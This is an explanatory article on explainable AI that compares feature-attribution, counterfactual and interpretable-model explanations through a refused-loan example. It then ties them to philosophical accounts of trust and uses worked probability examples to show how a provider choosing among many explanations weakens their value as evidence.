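# Explainable AI: trust, trustworthiness and the ethics of commercial explanations

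## What explainable AI is and why it was expected to build trust

Explainable AI (XAI) refers to methods and practices for explaining to people how or why an AI system produced an output, such as a diagnosis, a film recommendation or a credit decision. Most such systems now use machine learning, in which engineers fit a model to past cases instead of writing its rules. The fitted model may combine millions of numbers in ways that nobody can follow by reading them. People call such a model a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also applies the term to secret models, since a fairly simple model is just as opaque to outsiders if its owner won't publish it.

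People wanted explanations from AI before the term "explainable AI" existed. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, already had a substantial explanation component (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026, *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*). Programs of that generation reasoned by explicit rules, so they could print the steps behind a conclusion. Machine learning mostly replaced them because it worked better, but this meant losing the printable steps.

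Companies and researchers often promise that explaining an AI system will lead people to trust it. Trust here means a person's willingness to depend on a system or organisation when something is at stake.

### Four ways to explain a refused loan

A woman asks her bank for a loan. She earns £30,000 a year, has some credit-card debt and has been in her job for two years. The bank feeds these facts into a model, which estimates how likely she is to repay. The estimate falls below the bank's threshold, so the bank refuses. She asks why. Researchers in explainable AI call the bank the explanation provider and the woman the explanation recipient.

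The bank could send her scores showing how much each input mattered. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of her application, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides the difference between her prediction and the model's average prediction among the inputs. Each input's share is its average effect over every order in which the inputs could be added.

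Suppose the average applicant has an 80% chance of repaying a loan and the model gives one applicant 55%. SHAP might assign −20 points to her income, −10 to her debt and +5 to her job, which together account for the 25-point gap. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the gap adds up correctly, gives nothing to absent inputs, and never lowers an input's score when the model changes to rely on it more. In practice, software usually approximates the scores. Martens and colleagues give an example in which generating a SHAP explanation twice with different random seeds produces two different sets of "important" features. In the statistics blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica writes that people who rely on SHAP often misunderstand it.

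A counterfactual explanation would be easier to read. It states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) uses an almost identical applicant, who earned £30,000 and would have got the loan at £45,000. Producing such a statement doesn't require understanding the model's internals, because it describes only how the output depends on the input. But paying off a card might also have changed the decision, as might a smaller raise together with a smaller debt. Wachter and colleagues accept this and suggest giving people several counterfactuals, since the smallest change isn't always the most useful one to know. This problem is called the multiplicity of explanations. One decision usually allows many technically acceptable explanations, and someone has to choose which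 to send.

The bank could also use a model simple enough to read directly. Rudin gives an example from criminal justice, a model that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, those three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use, which takes in more than 130 factors. Rudin thinks high-stakes decisions should use models like this instead of black boxes with after-the-fact explanations. An explanation that matched a black box everywhere would be the same as the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it misdescribes the model in one case out of ten.

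Many engineers reply that simpler models are less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth when the data is a table of meaningful facts. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, also prefer readable models where they are available, but doubt that a self-driving car could run on one. Rudin's argument is strongest for loan applications, which do consist of such facts.

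A language model could also write the applicant a paragraph saying that her income was low for the amount she requested and that her short time in the job added to the risk. This answer probably reads best of the four, but it has the loosest connection to the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, discuss systems in which a separate text generator learns from examples of written explanations and then supplies reasons for another model's output. This training teaches the generator to produce convincing reasons, but does not guarantee that they match what the other model did.

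### Who the explanation is for

A risk analyst at the bank may want to know why the model refused this applicant, mainly as evidence of how it treats other applicants. Simplified models suit this purpose. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) describes them as a way to teach trained professionals to predict what a complex system will do and how it might fail. The analyst can also compare the explanation with data from thousands of cases.

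By contrast, someone choosing a product, such as a borrower comparing lenders or a shopper looking at a recommended phone, is still free to leave. She wants to know whether the product suits her. She sees a handful of the system's outputs at most, and whoever explains them usually wants her to accept the offer.

The refused applicant didn't choose the system and can't opt out of its decision. Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020), in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, call people like her "imposed users". Wachter and colleagues propose that explanations should help such people understand the decision, give them grounds for contesting it, and show them what would bring a better result next time (later called recourse). A correct explanation can still do none of these things. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that sends a rejected applicant the hundred most important features, when a counterfactual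 would have shown her that another $200 of income was enough.

Gilpin and colleagues say explanations help engineers debug systems. For the people a decision affects, they list "trust and confidence building" first, ahead of risk assessment and decision support. Those people are also the least able to check what they are told.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output. It is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that researchers often conflate the two. The loan case shows why this is dangerous. Suppose, to use Martens and colleagues' example of an unfaithful explanation, the bank tells the applicant that it refused her because of unstable employment, but the model doesn't use employment stability at all. She has no reason to doubt the explanation, since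 lenders do care about such things. She may stay in a job she wanted to leave, and the real reason for the refusal goes unexamined.

The LIME paper gives the opposite case. Ribeiro and colleagues had a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into ones about atheism and ones about Christianity, and it got 94% of held-out messages right. LIME revealed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These are absurd reasons for calling a text atheist, but the explanation was accurate. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The absurdity exposed a bad model, which an explanation polished to sound sensible would have hidden.

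Readers can't tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to check would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people do better without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to spot the errors, even though none of the highlights would reflect the model's reasoning. They also think perfect faithfulness is unattainable and prefer to measure faithfulness by degrees.

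*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) is more critical of plausibility. It treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer, and describes pursuing it in AI explanations as "an ethical issue".

### How explanations came to promise trust

The link between explanation and trust predates the models that now seem to need explaining. Davis and colleagues trace it to the recommender systems of around 2000, programs that suggest films or products. Their developers understood how these programs worked and used explanations to win over a reluctant public. In 2000 Herlocker and colleagues tested which explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation. Bilgic and Mooney wrote in 2005 that users who want to benefit from a recommender must trust its suggestions and accept them, and a year later Pu and Chen were working on "trust-inducing interfaces".

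It was reasonable to want users to accept recommendations, because users who ignore a good recommender lose out. But this argument depends on the recommender being good, and measuring acceptance doesn't test that.

After AlexNet, a deep neural network, did strikingly well in an image-recognition contest in 2012, researchers were unsure why their own systems worked, much like the wary customer, and wanted explanations to help diagnose them. The LIME paper, published in 2016, treats explanation as a means to both trust and diagnosis. Ribeiro and colleagues call explanation important for "getting humans to trust and use machine learning effectively", provided that the explanations are faithful and intelligible, and cite Herlocker's finding on acceptance in support. They also want to help people recognise when a model does not deserve trust.

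Their best-known experiment serves the second purpose. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies. Every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier at first, but only three did after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow. The number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

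That is a striking drop, but it comes from a small sample of well-prepared people. They saw only a bad model, so the drop could reflect either better judgement or a general loss of trust in the system. Another of their experiments helps separate the two. Crowd workers with no machine-learning training compared explanations from two text classifiers. One scored 94.0% on the standard test but only 57.3% on new web pages; the other scored 88.6% and 69.0%. The workers generally picked the second, better classifier, though anyone going by the test scores would have picked the first.

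Yet the same paper describes an image model that labelled an acoustic guitar as electric. LIME traced the mistake to the fretboard, and Ribeiro and colleagues comment that such an explanation "enhances trust in the classifier (even if the top predicted class is wrong)", because the error was at least understandable. That may be fair to the classifier, but it shows how easily people can take an explanation of a mistake as a reason for confidence.

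In August 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave the field its name and much of its funding. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals, set the goal of enabling users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Trusting appropriately includes withholding trust from a system that is likely to fail. Slides by the programme's manager, Gunning (2017), list "When do you fail?" among the questions a user should be able to ask a system. But DARPA's call also invited techniques that use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning, which fits poorly with the stated goal.

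Within days, DSIAC's *DARPA Artificial Intelligence Project Aims to Help Humans and Machines Get along* (2016), an item on a defence information site, dropped the word "appropriately" and gave the goal as "understand, trust, and manage". Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself* (2016) presented distrust as the obstacle to making full use of AI. Researchers were not much more careful. Lundberg and Lee kept the qualifier in 2017, but stated as fact that interpreting a model's output "engenders appropriate user trust". The introduction to *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), a study of how uncertain LIME's own explanations are, cites the LIME paper for the claim that explanations can help increase users' trust. Even Jacovi and Goldberg, who are strict about faithfulness, describe the goal of explanations in decision support as being to "increase the degree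 of trust" and, in the same sentence, to help the user tell whether a decision is likely to be correct.

In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) call the assumption that explaining a system raises trust in it the "explainability-trust hypothesis". They report mixed evidence for it, and think researchers have worried far more about people ignoring good systems than about people following bad ones.

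So the word "trust" has covered two aims from early on, acceptance and judgement. Martens and colleagues include both in their list of purposes, as increasing a system's acceptance and revealing its erroneous reasoning. The aims hardly conflict when a decision is sound, which may be why people so seldom separated them, but they do conflict when the decision is wrong. If the bank has misjudged the applicant, an explanation that serves acceptance leaves her content with the refusal, even though she would go back to complain if the explanation had helped her judge it.

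The bank would presumably prefer the first outcome, and it has some room to choose among the many possible explanations. Davis and colleagues observe that people who recommend trust as the measure of a good explanation tend to want their own models adopted. This leaves open whether explanations give people grounds for trusting a system or only make them more willing to accept its output, and whether it matters that whoever offers the explanation profits from its effect.

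## Trust, trustworthiness and warranted trust

Before anyone applied them to AI, philosophers had already drawn most of the distinctions needed to tell well-founded trust from mere acceptance.

In *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier (1986) complained that moral philosophers had said strangely little about trust, and began by distinguishing it from reliance. People rely on many things about one another, including habits and fears. Kant's neighbours, for example, used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them. Trusting someone means depending on her good will. It gives her an opportunity to do harm and shows confidence that she won't take it.

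In one of Baier's examples, someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop, and customers with nowhere else to go keep buying there. They may rely on the shopkeeper to take precautions, because poisoned food is bad for profits. They may also trust him to want them unharmed, at least as long as his good will doesn't stop him from increasing his profits.

Baier analyses trust as a three-place relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. B has some discretion over how to look after C, and can fail by doing too much, like a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple. A loan applicant trusts the bank with her financial records and, if she asks for reasons, trusts it to give an honest account of how it used them. The bank has a lot of discretion over that account because one decision can have many technically acceptable explanations.

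Baier also proposes a test of whether a trust relationship is morally decent. Each party relies on some quality in the other to keep the relationship going, and the relationship is bad to the extent that these qualities would weaken if the people who have them knew that the other party relied on them. A marriage fails the test if the husband relies on his wife's fear of his revenge, or if she relies on his gullibility. Relying on someone's professional pride passes, because people don't usually take less pride in their work when they learn that others rely on that pride. A bank would fail if it relied on applicants not knowing that it had picked the most soothing of ten available explanations, since the explanation would no longer soothe applicants who found out. Baier offers the test tentatively. She admits that it hardly applies to brief encounters, so it may not suit a single loan refusal,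 and that some proper trust, such as trust in intelligence officers, depends on ignorance.

Katherine Hawley's account bases trust on commitment rather than good will, which is a lot to expect of a bank. *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* (Tallant, 2017) sets out and amends this account. On Hawley's view, you trust someone to do something if you believe she has a commitment to doing it and you rely on her to meet that commitment. You distrust her if you believe she has the commitment but don't rely on her to meet it. Commitments can be implicit or unwelcome, and some come with a job. Neither trust nor distrust is appropriate where there is no commitment. For example, we don't blame a shelf for dropping books, and an armed stranger who spares you in a lawless desert hasn't shown himself trustworthy, because he never committed to sparing you.

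Tallant offers a counterexample to Hawley's definition of distrust. Hilary is sure that an online retailer will keep its promise to deliver before Christmas, but buys from a local shop because she likes to support local businesses. By Hawley's definition she distrusts the retailer, which seems wrong. The problem goes away if distrust means not relying on someone because you doubt they will do what they promised. This matters to anyone who measures trust in an AI system by whether people follow its advice. A doctor might ignore a diagnostic program because she wants to keep her own skills sharp, without doubting the program.

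Reliance is easier to study than trust. Hawley, following the philosopher Richard Holton, defines relying on someone to do something as acting on the supposition that she will do it. Relying on an AI system therefore means acting on its output. Researchers can observe people doing this, but they usually have to ask people about trust.

### Placing trust well

Asking people whom they trust has its own problems. In the lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill mentions a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said so of journalists. Such figures record attitudes to whole professions, which people can hold whatever the evidence. They don't help a patient decide whether to believe a particular doctor. O'Neill also rejects the inference marketers sometimes make from trust to trustworthiness, as in the claim that 50,000 buyers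 of a biscuit can't be wrong.

O'Neill's main point is that trust is valuable to the person who gives it only if it is well placed. Misplaced trust can be valuable to people "in the business of duping others". In her TEDx talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she says that "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life", and cites the people who put their savings with the fraudster Bernard Madoff as an example of too much trust. She would rather people trusted the trustworthy and no one else. To do that, they need evidence of a particular person's or institution's honesty, competence, reliability and motives. Such evidence is hard to get, partly because untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness.

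The evidence also has to be usable. O'Neill observes that institutions spent twenty or thirty years raising standards of accountability to increase trust, while polls generally showed trust falling. Some of that decline reflects real corruption and incompetence, but she also blames accountability systems that produce information non-experts can't assess. A bank that sends a rejected applicant the scores of a hundred features makes the same mistake.

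### Whether anyone can trust a machine

These accounts concern people and institutions, and Ryan (2020) argues in *In AI We Trust* that it is wrong to extend them to software. He criticises the European Commission's expert group on AI, which asked in its 2019 guidelines for trustworthiness in AI technology itself, as well as in the people and organisations around it.

Ryan breaks trust into five components. If A trusts B to do something, A is confident that B will do it, believes that B is competent to do it, and is vulnerable to B's actions. A may also feel betrayed if B fails, and A expects B to act out of good will or a commitment to their relationship. AI can meet the first three conditions. But software feels nothing for the people who depend on it and can't take responsibility for letting them down, so it has no good will or commitment and can't betray anyone. When it fails, the right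 response is disappointment, as it is when a lift is out of order.

Some philosophers defend a less demanding account, on which trusting a person or system to do something just means rationally predicting that they will do it. AI can easily be trusted in this sense. Ryan replies that this account describes reliance rather than trust, and borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats the women on his staff well because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him to behave, but it would be odd to say that they trust him.

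Ryan argues that "trustworthy AI" is a category mistake, because it applies "trustworthy" to the wrong kind of thing, and that people should say "reliable AI" instead. He thinks calling a machine trustworthy shifts responsibility away from the people who make and use it. A car manufacturer, for example, would want to blame a crash on its software's decisions.

One reply is to allow a separate kind of trust for artefacts. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh suggests that people can have "quasi trust" in machines that appear to them as something like other people. Ryan calls this misplaced trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, by Jacovi and Miller with Ana Marasović and Yoav Goldberg (2021), also defends a separate notion. It keeps the word "reliance" for automation to which people attribute no intentions, and points out that people do attribute intentions to AI. This is a weak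 defence against Ryan, because he wants to correct that habit. But the paper's definitions hardly need this defence, because they concern what the system can do, what the user believes about it and what she stands to lose, and Ryan grants that all of these apply to AI.

A different reply is that people can trust the company behind the system, and Ryan accepts this. eBay's users rely on its algorithms to show them related products, but they trust the company, or the people who work there, to protect them from scams. Similarly, a loan applicant can rely on the bank's model to estimate her chance of repaying, and trust the bank to tell her honestly why it refused her. When the bank profits from the explanation it gives, her trust in the bank is the main issue, because the bank, unlike its model, can have good or ill will.

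Jacovi and Miller leave out trust in the developer. They treat it as trust between people and think their tests of whether trust is warranted don't apply to it. A person can trust both the model and the bank if trust is understood broadly as a willingness to depend. Ryan's objection is a good reason to keep asking which of them she is trusting.

### Trust in a stated contract

Researchers often write about trust in AI without saying what people are trusting the system to do. Jacovi and Miller call this the contract, an idea they adapt from Hawley and Tallant, and insist that it be stated. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the system to keep the contract if she believes it can and accepts being vulnerable to what it does.

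The contract might be accuracy, equal treatment of races, or protection of private data, and a system can deserve trust under one contract while breaking another. In credit scoring, the loan officer risks lending to someone who will default, while the applicant risks being refused a loan she deserves. A model that turned nearly everyone down would protect the officer from defaults but serve applicants badly.

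Jacovi and Miller conclude that trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its correct outputs from its incorrect ones. They imagine a model that chooses between two options and is right half the time, no better than chance. A user then learns from an explanation that the model is usually right about one group of people and usually wrong about another. The model is no more accurate, but the user now knows when to believe it.

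Their definition also rules out trust where the user perceives no risk. Asking people whether they trust a model that does a trivial task therefore measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. Jacovi and Miller looked at ERASER, a collection of seven language datasets for testing explanations, and judged that only two or three involved enough effort and risk for trust to be relevant.

Trust is warranted, on their account, if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a medical program has an attractive interface and makes accurate predictions, both because its maker had a large budget. If doctors trust it because of the interface, someone could secretly ruin the predictions and the doctors would trust it as much as before. Their trust was unwarranted even while the program was accurate and no patient came to harm. If they trust it because it is accurate, ruining the predictions would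 lower their trust.

Researchers could test how much of people's trust in a system is warranted by measuring that trust, changing how trustworthy the system really is, and measuring trust again. They could handicap the model, improve it, or replace it with an oracle that is always right. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the original trust was warranted. Jacovi and Miller found little existing work of this kind.

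Like the interface, an explanation can produce unwarranted trust, and it does so if it would read equally well whether the model was good or bad. Jacovi and Miller say an explanation warrants trust only if the user understands the model's true reasoning and that reasoning matches her prior idea of how such decisions should be made. A small decision tree is easy to follow, but it won't help a layperson who has no idea how an expert would decide the case. She could instead rely on how the system has performed in tests, much as patients trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. That works only if the tests resemble the cases in which she will depend on the system.

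Ferrario and Loi (2022) point out in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* that the causal definition does not specify how much trust is appropriate. Trust and trustworthiness both come in degrees, so a person's trust might drop a little every time the system gets worse and still be far too high.

### When explainability fosters trust

Ferrario and Loi add a requirement about behaviour. They belong to a school that understands trust as relying on something without monitoring it, so the more a person checks, the less she trusts. On their account, explainability fosters trust in an AI system if and only if it supports a justified belief that the system is trustworthy, the system's trustworthiness also causes that belief, and the belief leads the person to monitor the system less.

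They illustrate this with four physicians. The first has used the system many times, has learned its error patterns and discussed its logic with the engineers, and now rarely checks it. The second also has good reason to think it useful but still checks it carefully. The third is an enthusiast who rarely checks it because colleagues praised it or because it is pleasant to use. The fourth has never used it and checks everything. Only the first physician, who rarely checks and has good reason not to, shows the kind of trust that explainability would have to foster.

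Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations can justify trust in medical AI. Tests on many cases measure how often a system is right, which an explanation of an output doesn't do, and they work just as well on a system that nobody can explain. It would be unjustified to rate an explainable model with limited testing above an unexplainable one that has succeeded in many more and more varied cases. Nor does an explanation justify checking less, since a physician who uses it to examine a suspicious output is still monitoring the system. Engineers can use explanations to find and fix faults, but the physician's reason for trusting the repaired system is that it does well in tests.

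They are more hopeful about the pair formed by the AI and the physician who uses it. Suppose a dermatologist and an image classifier disagree about whether a lesion is cancerous. The classifier is more accurate on average than dermatologists with his experience, so he hesitates to overrule it. Then an explanation shows that the pixels that mattered most lie far from the lesion, which gives him a reason to prefer his own judgement. If explanations help doctors overrule the AI's mistakes often enough, the pair will make fewer mistakes than it would without them, and patients will have better reason to trust it.

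This conclusion depends heavily on defining trust as the absence of checking. On the broader definition, a physician who checks some outputs and acts on the rest is still willing to depend on the system, so he trusts it to some extent. Ferrario and Loi also argue a priori, so whether explanations help doctors catch errors remains an empirical question. But their point about what explanations are useful for doesn't depend on the definition, and it is uncomfortable for the bank. A refused applicant might have grounds for trusting a loan officer who uses explanations to overrule the model's mistakes, but a letter explaining her refusal is no evidence that anyone did so.

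### The explainability-trust hypothesis

Most of the literature makes a simpler claim, the explainability-trust hypothesis. Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, state it as "Explainability is a suitable means for facilitating trust in a stakeholder". A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in the system, such as a user or a person it decides about. They also describe the intuition behind the hypothesis, which can be laid out in steps:

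1. An explanation helps a person understand how the system reached its output.
2. What she learns fits her expectations of how a good decision is made.
3. This fit is a reason to trust the system.
4. She responds to the reason by trusting the system more.

Kästner and colleagues give three ways in which this can fail. She may not be able to understand the explanation or use it to evaluate the system, so step 1 fails. The explanation may reveal a problem, in which case step 2 fails and the explanation should lower her trust. Or she may already trust the system as much as she can, so step 4 cannot happen. They cite experiments in which explanations reduced trust, had no effect on it or increased it, and conclude that nobody should assume the hypothesis in its general form.

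In each of these cases, trust fails to rise. Step 3 can fail in a more worrying way. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may fit the person's expectations perfectly without giving her any information about the system, and she may still trust the system more. If an experiment measured only trust, this result would count as a success for the hypothesis.

Whether gaining people's trust is a success depends on why someone wanted it. Kästner and colleagues distinguish a developer who wants more people to use a product from a society that wants reliable technology to get the trust it deserves. The developer may be happy with trust whether or not the product deserves it.

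They propose that engineers should aim primarily for trustworthiness instead of trust. They call a system trustworthy to a person in a given context if it works properly in that context and she would be justified in believing so if she came to believe it. They leave "works properly" deliberately vague. For example, a hiring system has to be fair to work properly, even if fairness isn't in its specification.

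The clause about justification makes trustworthiness relative to a person. A new cancer detector might be trustworthy to the engineer who built it, but not to an oncologist who knows nothing about its workings. For Jacovi and Miller, it would be equally trustworthy to both, since all that matters is whether it can keep the contract. For Kästner and colleagues, an accurate explanation can therefore make a system more trustworthy to the oncologist without changing the system, because it gives her a justification she lacked. This view is coherent, but a vendor could easily abuse it by advertising that explanations make its product "more trustworthy" when the product makes as many mistakes as ever. Good test results could also supply the justification, as Ferrario and Loi would insist.

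Kästner and colleagues give practical, moral and longer-term reasons for putting trustworthiness before trust. The practical reason is that designers have more control over trustworthiness than over trust, which depends on factors such as a person's past experiences, her friends' opinions and "clever marketing". This may be true of engineers, but it is less convincing for the companies that employ them, since companies control their own marketing and often do it well. The moral reason is stronger. An untrustworthy system in a courtroom is likely to do more wrong than a trustworthy one, whether or not the judge trusts it. The longer-term reason is that people who trust a bad system tend to lose that trust when it fails, while a good system can earn more trust over time. That should appeal to a company that expects to keep its customers, provided they can notice the failures, but a borrower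 whom a bank wrongly refused may never find out.

### Accepting more advice and judging it better

How often a user accepts a system's advice is different from how well she judges it. Suppose a system recommends one of two options in each of 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. A user accepts 70% of its right recommendations and 40% of its wrong ones. She gets 56 cases right by accepting right recommendations. She also rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones, which leaves her with the right option each time, so she gets 68 cases right in total.

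Then the provider adds persuasive explanations, and she accepts 90% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice. She now gets 72 cases right by accepting advice and 4 by rejecting it, for a total of 76. The provider could truthfully say that its explanations improved her decisions, but she would have got 80 right by accepting all the advice without reading any explanations.

Suppose the provider had sent explanations that exposed the system's mistakes, and she had accepted 85% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice. She would have got 84 cases right, 68 by accepting advice and 16 by rejecting it. That is four more than the 80 she would get by always agreeing, because she would have caught 16 errors and rejected only 12 pieces of good advice.

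Her discrimination between right and wrong advice is the rate at which she accepts right advice minus the rate at which she accepts wrong advice. The table shows this difference in percentage points, along with the results she would get if she behaved the same way with a system that is right in only 40 of 100 cases.

| Explanations | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Discrimination | Correct answers, system right in 80 | Correct answers, system right in 40 |
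|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 68 | 64 |
| Persuasive | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 76 | 48 |
| Exposing mistakes | 85% | 20% | 65 points | 84 | 82 |

With the worse system, the persuasive explanations lower her score from 64 to 48. As with the better system, they make her agree more and distinguish less between right and wrong advice. This helped with the better system only because most of the advice she newly accepted was right.

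If the system is right in a share *p* of cases, and the user accepts a share *a* of its right advice and *w* of its wrong advice, she is correct in a share *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*) of cases. The persuasive explanations raise *a* by 20 percentage points and *w* by 40, so they help only if 20*p* is greater than 40(1 − *p*), which requires the system to be right more than two-thirds of the time. If they raised both rates equally, it would have to be right more than half the time. A higher score therefore doesn't by itself show that the user is better at telling right advice from wrong, because she may just be accepting more advice from a system that is usually right.

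Better discrimination does show this. A user who accepts right and wrong advice equally often can't do better than the better of always agreeing and always disagreeing. But discrimination doesn't guarantee good results. Someone who accepts 30% of the right advice and none of the wrong advice has the same discrimination, 30 points, as the user without explanations, yet gets only 44 cases right with the better system because she rejects so much good advice. Part of a user's discrimination may also come from what she already knew, so a fair test compares her discrimination with and without the explanations.

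The same numbers show how discrimination relates to the causal test of warranted trust. Acceptance measures reliance, not trust, but researchers can still test whether it changes when the system changes. With the persuasive explanations, the user accepts 88 recommendations from the better system and 84 from the worse one, so halving the system's accuracy reduces her acceptances by only four. With the explanations that expose mistakes, her acceptances fall from 72 to 46. If her acceptance rates for correct and incorrect recommendations stay fixed, the drop equals the 40-point loss of accuracy multiplied by her discrimination, so a user with no discrimination would accept as many recommendations from the worse system as from the better one.

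## When an explanation is evidence about a system

To test whether people's trust in a system is warranted, Jacovi and Miller would change the system and see whether the trust changes too. A loan applicant can't do that, because she deals with one model and usually gets one explanation. But she can ask how likely a bad model would have been to give her an equally sensible explanation. If bad models give such explanations as often as good ones do, the explanation is no reason to trust the bank's model.

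### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, makes this precise. A model is sound, in the sense used here, if it does what the applicant depends on it to do, which is to judge applications accurately and on relevant facts. Suppose she first thinks there is a 70% chance that the bank's model is sound. Suppose also that sound models come with sensible-looking explanations 90% of the time, and unsound models 30% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the method works for any others.

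Out of 1,000 such models, 700 are sound, and 630 of those give her a sensible explanation. Of the 300 unsound models, 90 also give her one. If she gets a sensible explanation, the probability that the model is sound is therefore 630 / (630 + 90), or 0.875.

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates. Here it is 90 to 30, so a sensible explanation triples the odds that the model is sound, from 7:3 to 7:1. If unsound models produced a sensible explanation 85% of the time, an identical explanation would raise the probability only from 0.70 to 0.71, and she would learn almost nothing from it.

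Explanations that can raise her confidence in this way must also be able to lower it. In the original example, 280 of the 1,000 models give her an absurd explanation, and only 70 of those are sound, so her confidence should drop to 0.25. Averaged over all 1,000 models, it stays at 0.7. Informative explanations can raise trust on average only among people who started out too distrustful. If a company expects its explanations to raise everyone's trust regardless of how good the system is, those explanations aren't evidence about the system.

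Now suppose the bank can generate five independent explanations and show her the most sensible one. If the model is unsound, the chance that none of the five is sensible is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the bank can show her a sensible explanation about 83% of the time. It can almost always do so for a sound model, so seeing a sensible explanation raises the probability that the model is sound only from 0.7 to 0.74.

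| What the applicant sees | How often with a sound model | How often with an unsound model | Probability that the model is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensible explanation, unselected | 90% | 30% | 0.875 |
| One sensible explanation, where unsound models usually manage one too | 90% | 85% | 0.71 |
| The best of five explanations, which is sensible | almost 100% | 83% | 0.74 |
| All five explanations, all sensible | 59% | 0.2% | 0.998 |

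The bank hasn't made a false statement in any of these cases. All five explanations may be technically correct, and the bank may send the same one it would have sent without choosing. But selection makes a sensible explanation much weaker evidence that the model is sound, and an applicant who doesn't know about the selection will still put her confidence at 0.875. Of the 1,000 models, about 250 are now unsound but come with a sensible explanation, up from 90. Banks with sound models gain little from selecting, since most of their explanations were sensible anyway.

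The last row shows that having five explanations isn't itself a problem. If the bank had sent her all five and all had been sensible, she could have been nearly certain that the model was sound. If only three had been sensible, her confidence should have fallen to 0.56.

Independence is a strong assumption, because explanations of the same model tend to share its faults. If the five were always all sensible or all absurd, choosing among them would make no difference. But the bank could also make more attempts. With ten independent ones, 97% of unsound models would produce at least one sensible explanation, and seeing it should barely move the applicant's confidence from 0.7.

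### How much choice providers have

In practice, a provider can have far more than five explanations to choose from. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) examined explanations that an algorithm generates after a black box has made its decision. They found that with a common type of black-box model, every person in German Credit, a standard dataset with 20 features per borrower, had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations.

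In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) ran several counterfactual algorithms on one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One algorithm got the loan approved by changing only the entry for "bank account", and another by changing only "other investments". A third changed all 14 entries, including the applicant's sex.

Methods that score features disagree too. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to a single prediction about one person's income. SHAP gave a lot of weight to the first of the 12 features, while DiCE gave the most weight to the ninth. The methods were all working properly but measuring different things. LIME measures how the model behaves near the person's case, SHAP compares her with a reference group, and other methods measure how far she is from a different decision. Lundberg and Lee proved that there is only one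 proper way to divide up a prediction, but someone still has to choose SHAP's reference group. In a toy example with two groups of people, Bordt and colleagues moved almost all the weight from one feature to the other by comparing a person with everyone instead of with her own group.

They conclude that a complicated black box generally has no single true reason for a decision, even for an expert who can inspect it. Researchers can rule out bad explanation methods, such as ones whose results don't depend on the model. But many reasonable methods remain, and there is no fact about which is more correct.

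Explanations can also differ between models that behave almost identically. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The two models agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP gave different explanations for a prediction they shared. On the German Credit data, the researchers used one model to generate counterfactuals for a typical person and found that fewer than half still worked on another model that had made the same decision.

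One of their examples bears directly on the ratio in Bayes' rule. They trained a classifier on breast-cancer data until it was 96% accurate, then trained it again on random labels, so that there was nothing real to learn. The SHAP explanations of the two classifiers were hard to tell apart. The example shows only individual cases and doesn't measure how often readers would confuse the two. But a reader who couldn't tell the explanations apart would learn nothing from one about which classifier it came from.

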